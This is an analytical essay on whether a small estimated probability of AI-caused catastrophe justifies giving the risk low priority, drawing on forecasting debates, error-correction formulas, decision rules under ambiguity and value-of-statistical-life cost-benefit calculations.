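Humanity's survival is decent evidence about dangers that people have always faced. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old. If natural dangers such as volcanoes and asteroids had carried a 0.1% chance of extinction per century, the species would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 centuries, so the natural risk is probably lower. The calculation doesn't cover AI, because no AI system that could kill everyone existed during that time.

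Even for old dangers, our survival so far is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in a similar argument about physics experiments. Nobody is left on a destroyed planet to consult the record, so all observers find that their own planet has survived, whether the risk is tiny or they have been extremely lucky. Likewise, nobody alive can have witnessed a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction to date would have failed even in a very dangerous world.

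False alarms about smaller disasters are better evidence, because people would survive to notice if the predictions came true. They suggest that people who warn of doom tend to exaggerate, which is a fair reason to lower an estimate like Hubinger's 10%. How far to lower it depends on which past cases resemble AI (the "reference class"). Past technology scares suggest a very low number. A reader commenting on From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* asks why the other hominids don't count, since *Homo sapiens* was smarter and, in the reader's view, exterminated them. (Scientists still debate how they died out.) That comparison suggests a high number, and no data can settle which comparison is better.

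Counting the deaths AI has already caused doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that there are too few deaths to draw a good trend line. Any trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

### Long chains of conditions

Another argument for a low estimate is that many things would have to go wrong. The *Los Angeles Times* article "No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own" (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at RAND, who calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all involve "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold. He and his colleagues studied three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate climate manipulation. They concluded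 that all three require human action and that anyone attempting them would face significant constraints, though they wrote that extinction "cannot be ruled out".

From the New World makes the argument mathematically. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The post argues that probabilities in large, complex systems tend to be close to 0 or close to 1, so the fact that smaller disasters have happened is no reason to give an unprecedented one at least a 1% chance. It's right that there is no such minimum, since many unprecedented events deserve a probability far below 1%.

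The coin calculation, however, works only because one toss has no effect on the next. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires five things to go wrong: somebody builds superhuman AI, it has harmful goals, it escapes control, it gains enough power, and nobody stops it. A sceptic gives each step a 30% chance, multiplies the five together, and gets 0.24%. Now suppose the steps share a cause. There is a 20% chance that AI turns out far more capable than she expects, in which case each step has an 80% chance. Otherwise each has a 17.5% chance. Each step still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now 6.6%, 27 times as high.

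She can avoid the mistake by estimating each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. This method is correct but hard to carry out. By the fifth step, she has to imagine a world in which a superhuman system with harmful goals has already escaped and gained power, and most of what she knows is about a world where none of that has happened.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest, combines conditional probabilities and estimates about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, just above the 1% threshold. Bates thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. In the forum discussion, readers disputed the use of a geometric mean, and the reply conceded that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means, which would have given a higher figure.

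Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. The RAND researchers looked at three routes, and a reader of From the New World lists others, including a system trained towards a goal that turns out to be incompatible with life and a person who deliberately builds a destructive system. Ten separate routes with a 0.15% chance each would add up to about 1.5%. The reader asks whether he has real grounds for each small number or is just reluctant to write zero. If he is only reluctant, adding routes to raise the estimate is no better than adding steps to lower it, because anybody can make either list as long as they like.

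Small risks can also add up over time. A participant in the online discussion *What is the best critique of AI existential risk arguments?* says that surviving dangerous technologies requires avoiding catastrophe every time. If each new generation of AI carried an independent 0.2% risk, the total risk over twenty generations would be about 3.9%.

### Whether the estimate already counts society's reaction

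Sceptics also expect people to respond to danger before it becomes a catastrophe, and there was some evidence for this in 2026. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and tightened its controls after its own security incidents. But it also reports that Donald Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and that Mark Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown. Some reaction is likely, but nobody knows whether it would be strong enough.

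Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that the size of the risks is "something we could change with our actions" and that the right choices can make them very small. The blogger Zvi quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else would justify his company's strategy.

Most forecasts already include some expected reaction by society to the risk, and it's easy to count that reaction twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI would carry a 1.8% risk if nobody reacted, that a strong reaction would cut this to a tenth, and that the chance of a strong reaction is 80%. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.18% plus 0.2 × 1.8%, or about 0.5%. Lowering that estimate because society will react counts the reaction again. An argument against reacting should use the 1.8% figure, because the 0.5% assumes that a strong reaction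 is likely.

Few forecasters could say what their estimate would be if nobody acted to reduce the risk, because AI has no natural baseline of inaction. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) explains that the risk from asteroids can be estimated with human action left out, whereas AI would not exist without human action. The reader adds that companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions.

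### When the argument itself is wrong

A sceptic who has dealt with all of this may still have made a mistake she hasn't noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out how that possibility affects a small probability, using particle colliders as their test case. Some people had feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York or the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might produce a black hole, or a hypothetical substance called strange matter, that would consume the Earth. In response, an influential analysis for the New York collider put the chance of a strange-matter disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

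Ord and colleagues point out that a number like this is the chance of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. The overall chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the upright bar means "given that". The term P(X | not A) is the probability a person would fall back on after learning that the argument had failed, so "fallback" is a convenient name for it. Suppose a report puts a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and the fallback is also one in a thousand, the total is just over one in a million, or a thousand times the report's figure.

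Flaws in analyses are common enough to matter when an estimate is very small. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The strange-matter analysis took around 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, far more than two in a billion. It did contain a flaw, the survival problem, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still minute. A flaw mattered more in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers left out the contribution of one form of lithium and predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, when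 the actual yield was 15.

Now apply the formula to AI. A sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. She is 90% confident that it's sound, and she would say 5% if it turned out not to be:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%

That is nearly six times the figure her argument gives, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument fails. Even if the argument put the risk at zero, her total would still be 0.5%. The table shows how the total depends on her confidence in the argument and the estimate she would fall back on if it failed.

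| Confidence in the 0.1% argument | Fallback 1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 0.59% | 1.09% |
| 70% | 0.37% | 1.57% | 3.07% |

At 90% confidence, the total passes 1% once the fallback exceeds about 9%. That much confidence may not be reasonable, because nobody has a tested theory of how superhuman AI would behave, whereas the collider physicists had well-tested theories to work with.

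Estimates far below 1% are more sensitive to the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. A participant in the discussion of critiques mentions an anonymous academic who reviewed a report on power-seeking AI and put the risk below 1 in 100,000. If there is a 5% chance that the academic's reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total risk is about 0.05%, or fifty times as high. That is still far below 1%, so another participant overstates the case by claiming that no rational argument from current evidence could get anyone below 1%.

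### What the formula can't do

The obvious weakness is that the fallback, the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, needs its own justification. Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider, "we really have very little idea" what it should be, so they work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the risk is acceptable only if the fallback is below 0.15%. They see no good reason to set it that low.

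The same method works for AI. The sceptic in the example has to explain why her fallback is below 9%, though she doesn't have to defend exactly 5%. If she uses the median from the AI Impacts survey, she is relying on people she thinks are wrong. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead makes her total only 0.13%. The formula therefore shows which further number a low estimate depends on, but doesn't refute the estimate.

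This correction is meant for a probability that comes out of an argument. It shouldn't be applied to every low number, because a careful forecaster may already have allowed for the chance that she is wrong. Some of the superforecasters presumably did this before answering, and adding the correction to their 0.38% would then count the same doubt twice.

Correcting an unknown error in an extremely low estimate would usually raise it, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that very high estimates have the opposite problem, and arguments for a high risk of AI catastrophe can be wrong. Talking Points Memo relays a complaint by Gary Marcus that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster starting. Suppose someone's argument for a 20% risk is only 50% likely to be sound, and her estimate would be 0.1% without it.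 Her overall estimate is then about 10%. A 50% doubt has halved her estimate, whereas a 10% doubt multiplied the sceptic's by six. To get below 1%, she would have to be about 95% sure that the argument fails.

Some people are suspicious of that asymmetry because it seems to let any frightening story raise the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues consider somebody who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen and that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel. AI is a harder case because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe, and they disagree about how plausible those are.

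A sceptic can bring her total back down by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The Large Hadron Collider's defenders did this for black holes. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see. Suppose the sceptic has two independent arguments about AI, each putting the risk at 0.1% and each 90% likely to be sound. The chance that both fail is 1%. If she puts the risk at 5% in that case, her total is 0.15%, down from 0.59% with one argument. But it is difficult to find independent arguments. For example, unexpectedly fast progress would defeat both "superhuman AI is a long way off" and "engineers will have time to make it safe".

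### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against every number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject all of these inputs, the 0.1% as much as the 5%. They argued this in July 2024 and again in September 2026. In the 2024 version, they write that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic.

A forecaster can reason from past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, which is accurate enough for insurance. Philip Tetlock has defended extending this method to political events. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work in politics, but they think no past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent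 system.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a model of how the world works. That is possible for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and know roughly how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. No comparable model exists for AI, where the unknowns concern future technology and government.

Without past cases or a model, an estimate rests only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". As evidence, they cite the 2022 tournament, in which participants' answers remained far apart after months of debate. The middle half of estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12% among AI experts and from nearly zero to 1% among superforecasters.

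Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors in these estimates overstate the risk. They argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. They find the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk less persuasive, and set them aside on the grounds that people who want to restrict others have to prove their case. In their view, a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

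Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weakens both premises of the case for low priority, though some readers will take it as support for that case. They reject "below 1%" along with every other figure, and they also reject the rule that a chance near 1% warrants little attention. They write that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would imply raising spending by orders of magnitude and considering measures as drastic as stopping AI development. This is why they want better evidence before anyone uses such a figure.

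Narayanan and Kapoor's case supports a narrower conclusion, that governments shouldn't impose restrictions if the burden of proof lies with people who want them and those people can't meet it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander would add that the policies should also help if it's high.

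Their later writing fills part of the gap with reasons that don't depend on a probability of extinction. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restricting access to powerful models gains only a few months, because freely downloadable models follow closely behind the best closed ones, and that the restrictions would have to grow to keep working. It favours resilience, meaning a society that can absorb attacks, and suggests screening synthetic biology orders, paying people who report software flaws, and testing the defences of hospitals and power grids.

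Most of these measures protect against people who misuse AI. They would do less against a system that escaped control by itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is unlikely for other reasons. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes those reasons, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. So even people who have stopped exchanging percentages still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

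In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people are researching them.

### What forecasters say in reply

Hickman (2024) replied to the original essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She works for Metaculus, so she has a stake. She thinks probabilities are useful even for rare and unique events and can help with policy. In her view, they add to other tools such as scenario planning and make people accountable, because a public record shows who has been right about AI progress.

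Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones, so the disagreement is mainly over forecasts of extinction. A good record on milestones is little evidence that a forecaster's extinction estimates are reliable. A better defence of probabilities is that they make disagreement visible. Two officials who both call the risk "serious" may have 0.1% and 20% in mind, and they would discover this only by giving numbers.

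Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in their reply to Taleb, also argue that a government can both improve its probability estimates and prepare for shocks to the whole system. That seems right, but the preparation can't wait for better estimates. Taleb advises guarding against ruinous risks without waiting for a good estimate, and someone who follows that advice would not accept a small probability as a reason to give AI low priority.

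### Choosing with a range of 0.01% to 10%

A person who finds no single figure convincing still has to decide what to do. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* notes that there is no empirical method for calculating the probability, "yet rejecting the prediction does not require rejecting the precaution". One way to proceed is to use a range. For example, an official might consider anything from 0.01% to 10% defensible and decline to narrow it further.

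She can't settle whether her estimate should be above or below 1% by averaging the two ends, because the arithmetic mean is about 5%, the geometric mean is about 0.3%, and she has no evidence for choosing one over the other.

An invented example shows what she can do instead. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000 units. A research programme costs 5 units and cuts the risk by a tenth, while tight restrictions on AI cost 300 units and halve it. An option's "regret" is how much worse it does than the best available option at the same probability.

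| Option | Expected loss at 0.01% | Expected loss at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Research | 5.9 | 905 | 105 |
| Restrictions | 300.5 | 800 | 299.5 |

The most cautious way to use a range is to act only if the same option is best at every probability in it. Here the best option changes across the range. Doing nothing is best below 0.5%, research is best between 0.5% and about 7.4%, and restrictions are best above that. This rule therefore gives her no recommendation, which in practice often means doing nothing.

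Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this in 1961 with urns of red and black balls. People would rather bet on a known half-and-half mixture than on an unknown one. One formal version of ambiguity aversion judges each option by its expected loss at the worst probability in the range. That is 10% here, so the official chooses restrictions. The drawback is that whoever sets the top of the range controls the decision. If the top were 5%, the expected losses would be 550 units for restrictions, 455 for research and 500 for doing nothing, so she would choose research.

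Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is research. It uses both ends of the range, so one alarming estimate can't decide the matter. But adding an option can change the result even if nobody chooses that option. Suppose a complete halt to AI development would cost 500 units and remove the risk entirely. The largest regret for research rises to 405, because the halt does much better than research at 10%. The largest regret is 499 for the halt and 300 for restrictions, so the official switches from research to restrictions.

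The mild form of the precautionary principle, stated in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applying it still requires an estimate of the risk, because in the example research is cost-effective only if the risk is above 0.5%, and restrictions only if it is above 6%. The strict form forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. It would rule out advanced AI, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions could raise the risk, it would rule out the restrictions too.

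A trustworthy figure below 1% would still be very useful to this official. With a range of 0.01% to 1%, restrictions are the wrong choice under every rule except the strict form of precaution, because they cost at least 300 units and prevent an expected loss of at most 50. Research remains a close call. Compared with doing nothing, its largest regret is 4.9 units rather than 5, and it does slightly better under the worst-case rule.

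The example leaves out one benefit of research: it might narrow the range before anyone has to decide about restrictions. For a similar reason, *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments spend now on the capacity to oversee powerful AI, because nobody knows which dangers and benefits it will bring. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change but give related advice. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to them, they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a top policy goal.

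## What a chance below 1% is worth in expected losses

The 10,000 units in that example were invented, but governments do assign a dollar value to each death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Multiplying that value by the number of people who would die and by the chance that they will gives the expected loss in dollars, which is roughly what a country should be willing to pay to remove the danger.

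The sum per death is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk. Some ask people directly, while others look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous jobs or what shoppers pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million, though this doesn't mean anyone would accept death for that amount.

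### The sum for the United States

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, March 2026 version) sets the value of a statistical life in the US at $14.2 million for 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the population at 341.8 million. If AI killed everyone, the loss of American lives alone would therefore come to about $4.85 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion).

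| Chance that everyone dies | Expected loss | Worth of cutting the chance by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $48.5 trillion | $4.85 trillion |
| 0.1% | $4.85 trillion | $485 billion |
| 0.01% | $485 billion | $48.5 billion |

The forecasting studies define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people. If Americans die at the same rate as everyone else, the sums for such a catastrophe are at least a tenth as large. Even then, cutting a 0.01% chance by a tenth would be worth nearly $5 billion. By this method, a chance below 1% could be worth anything from nothing to trillions of dollars.

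### Where the multiplication breaks

No country could pay the full $4.85 quadrillion, which is about 25 times the net worth of all American households and nonprofit organisations ($195.9 trillion; Federal Reserve, 2026). Removing a 1% chance would be worth $48.5 trillion, or about a year and a half of US output.

The totals become implausibly large because economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid very small risks. Someone who pays $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death may be unable to pay $142,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, so multiplying up overstates what people would pay for large reductions. But cutting a 0.1% risk by a tenth is a change of 1 in 10,000, the size economists usually ask about. The method is therefore more reliable for modest cuts in small risks than for the very large totals.

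A harder problem is that everyone would die at once. A roofer who accepts extra pay for dangerous work knows that if he dies, his children will inherit the money and his town will carry on. He might pay more to prevent a catastrophe that destroyed those too. On the other hand, people may pay partly to spare their families grief and poverty, and extinction would leave no families to suffer either. Nobody has measured the net effect. The usual value placed on a life seems more likely to be too low than too high, since people would lose far more than their own lives.

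Governments also have to consider dangers together. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that every possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects how much people should pay to avoid the others, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. If five dangers with a 1% chance each were considered separately, each would justify spending $48.5 trillion. The total would be about $243 trillion, which is more than Americans own.

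### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid the enormous totals by costing a particular package of measures to reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They expect the package to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a 1.85% chance of one over the decade.

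Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower this chance by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. The package passes a cost-benefit test even with no value placed on future generations.

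Those assumptions are deliberately cautious. If the reduction is 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, and each life is valued at $11.8 million with a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The result is less secure if the starting risk is below 1%. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk. If the total risk were 0.5% and the package removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about $175 billion on the cautious assumptions, less than half the cost. On the more generous assumptions, the benefit would be about $2.2 trillion, and the package would pay for itself at any starting risk above about 0.09%.

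Most of the money, however, would be spent on pandemics. Shulman and Thornley think outbreaks the size of Covid-19 justify that spending even if larger catastrophes are ignored. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. That sum is worth spending, on their cautious figures and counting only Americans alive today, if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. They don't prove that it would, and they offer the 0.1-point reduction for the whole package as a plausible minimum, not a measurement.

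### How much of national income to spend

The economist Charles Jones starts from what people did in the pandemic. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity when Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, he builds a model of a society that can spend part of its income for ten years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. The risk after spending *x* is

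δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share that money can remove, and α is how quickly it works. In the main case δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

| Risk without spending | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
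|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 0.1% | Nothing | 0.10% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks spread evenly between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mainly where the risk was low and hard to reduce. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

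The large spending shares look too high given the draft's own numbers. In the main case, Jones values removing *all* the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The cause seems to be that his equation measures the value of a life in single years of income but compares it with ten years of spending. If so, the value has to be divided by ten before solving the equation. Spending would then be worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, instead of about 0.24% in the draft, and the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero.

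That correction supports low priority only if prevention is as ineffective as Jones assumes. In his main case, the first $10 billion would remove roughly a ten-thousandth of the risk. If early research reduces the risk by much more than that, some spending is worthwhile at far lower probabilities of catastrophe.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks whether to develop AI at all. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Slides by Jones (2025) put the largest chance worth accepting at 33% for people with log utility, whose extra happiness from money falls off slowly as they get richer. For people who care less about getting richer once they are comfortable, it drops to 2% or less, because the extra wealth adds too little to their lives to justify a larger risk of death. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even these people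 would accept about 25%, since it makes little difference to them whether they die from cancer or AI.

At a chance below 1%, the log-utility and medical versions both favour going ahead. The version with comfortable people may not, because its limit of "2% or less" could be below 1%. These results are a better argument against a ban than against safety research, since a risk worth taking can still be worth reducing. They also depend on which alternatives are considered. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of Jones's paper, adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI, and finds that they weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

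### The probability that spending implies

Richard Posner, then a federal judge, worked backwards from government spending to the probability of catastrophe it implied. His book *Catastrophe*, which Parson (2007) reviews in *The Big One*, covers asteroids, accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Reason reports a talk in which Posner imagined a plague attack that killed 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total loss of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. If it weighed costs against benefits and expected that money to remove the whole danger, dividing the spending by the loss implies a 1 in 500,000 chance of an attack each year.

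Shulman and Thornley put spending against AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year. Against a loss of $4.85 quadrillion, spending $100 million a year would break even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 49 million if it removed all the danger, or 1 in 4.9 million if it removed a tenth. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. The spending figure is a few years old, but even a hundred times as much would break even at a chance below the superforecasters' estimate.

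Posner's method can reveal when nobody has compared a budget with a probability, but not what officials believe. They may spend little because they think the chance is tiny, because they doubt that money would help, or because no voter has asked them to do more. An official who says the chance is 0.5% but spends as if it were one in several million should tell the public which of these reasons applies.

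### When the rarest outcomes dominate

The calculations so far assumed a single size of loss, but a disaster could be small, large or total. The expected loss is then the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its chance. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1% chance, a $10 trillion loss a 0.1% chance, a $100 trillion loss a 0.01% chance, and so on without end. Each adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Economists say that such a distribution has a fat tail. If the chance instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the total would be about $11 billion.

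Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people don't know how the underlying system works. They have to estimate how widely outcomes vary as well as which outcome is typical. Limited data can't rule out a very wide spread, and learning more doesn't fully solve this problem. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, under certain assumptions about how strongly people dislike risk, the expected loss then has no upper limit and cost-benefit analysis can't give an answer.

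In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agrees with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution matters a lot, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One is that society would pay without limit to avoid a vanishingly small chance of ruin. According to Bailey, in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, Nordhaus illustrated this by saying that the world would have to be willing to spend $10 trillion to prevent a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. People plainly aren't willing to do that. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

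Nordhaus's objection to an infinite expected loss is convincing. The theorem matters little once each life has a fixed dollar value, because the loss of American lives then can't exceed $4.85 quadrillion. Weitzman's simpler point still holds, though. Planning only for the likely disasters leaves out most of the expected loss. The LEAP superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a much smaller AI disaster by 2050, which is an expected loss of $70 billion if the damage is $100 billion. The 0.38% chance of extinction in the 2022 tournament adds about $18 trillion.

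*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats ruin as a harm that lasts forever and is therefore infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any nonzero chance of it. On that view, a low probability never justifies low priority, but there is also no way to choose between a danger with a 1% chance and one a billion times less likely.

### What future generations add

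Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Jones adds only one future generation, as large as the present population, and counts each member at twice the remaining life of an average American alive now. This triples the stakes and raises the best level of spending in his model at a 1% risk from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. At a 0.1% risk, the draft model gave zero, but solving it with the larger stakes gives about 2.6%. The doubt about ten years of costs applies to these figures too.

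Longtermists, the philosophers who put the long-term future first, go much further. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) note in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future.

At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the benefit to living Americans alone can justify a modest research programme. If $10 billion of research removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worth $485 billion to them. At a one-in-a-million chance, removing a tenth of the risk would be worth only $485 million, about a twentieth of the programme's cost. Tripling the stakes would not close that gap, but counting a trillion future people as fully as living ones would multiply the stakes about 125 times and make the programme worthwhile.

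Governments don't ordinarily allow this in their accounting, because they discount benefits by how far off they are. At 3% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about 5% of one saved today, and at 7% for about 0.1%. The case at one in a million therefore rests on a willingness to act on tiny chances of vast value, and on the moral claim, which many people reject, that it is a great loss if someone never exists.

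Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't base policy on the claim that the loss of future generations is overwhelming, because that claim could justify cutting pensions and medical care to buy minute reductions in risk. They would count only what present citizens are willing to pay for the sake of people not yet born. If each American paid $5 a year, that would come to about $1.7 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley would spend on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild.

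*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction weakens people's reason to invest in preventing it, because they discount the future more when they may not have descendants to benefit. This effect is small for a risk below 1% spread over decades.

### The probability at which low priority wins

Each method has a break-even probability of catastrophe, above which a measure is worth its cost. In the simple version, this is the measure's cost divided by the product of the share of the risk it removes and the total value of the lives at stake. For $10 billion of research that removes a tenth of the risk, it is $10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $4.85 quadrillion), or about one in 49,000.

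| Method | What the spending achieves | Spending fails below |
|---|---|---|
| Simple expected loss | $10 billion removes a tenth of the risk | 0.002% |
| Simple expected loss | $1 trillion removes half | 0.04% |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious figures | $10 billion removes a tenth | 0.02% |
| Jones, as drafted | A year's GDP removes a quarter | 0.24% |
| Jones, with ten years of costs | A year's GDP removes a quarter | 2.4% |
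| Ruin as infinite harm | Any reduction at all | No such point |

Only the last row counts future generations. The finite break-even points differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mainly because the money buys different amounts of safety. The value placed on a life matters much less, because doubling it only halves each break-even point. The table gives no reason to treat 1% as the cutoff for low priority. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% should fund the research in the first row but reject any spending on the terms of the fifth.

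Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, consider a risk over about ten years, whereas the superforecasters' median of 0.03% for extinction covers the period to 2050. On the simple calculation, 0.03% is high enough to justify cheap and fairly effective research. It is close to the break-even point on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, and too low to justify a trillion-dollar restriction that halves the risk. The AI experts' 1.1% by 2050 is high enough in all three cases. The anonymous academic's estimate for power-seeking AI, less than 1 in 100,000, is below every finite break-even point in the table, so for him the argument for low priority succeeds unless he also counts a great many people who haven't been born.

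## Whether small probabilities may be ignored altogether

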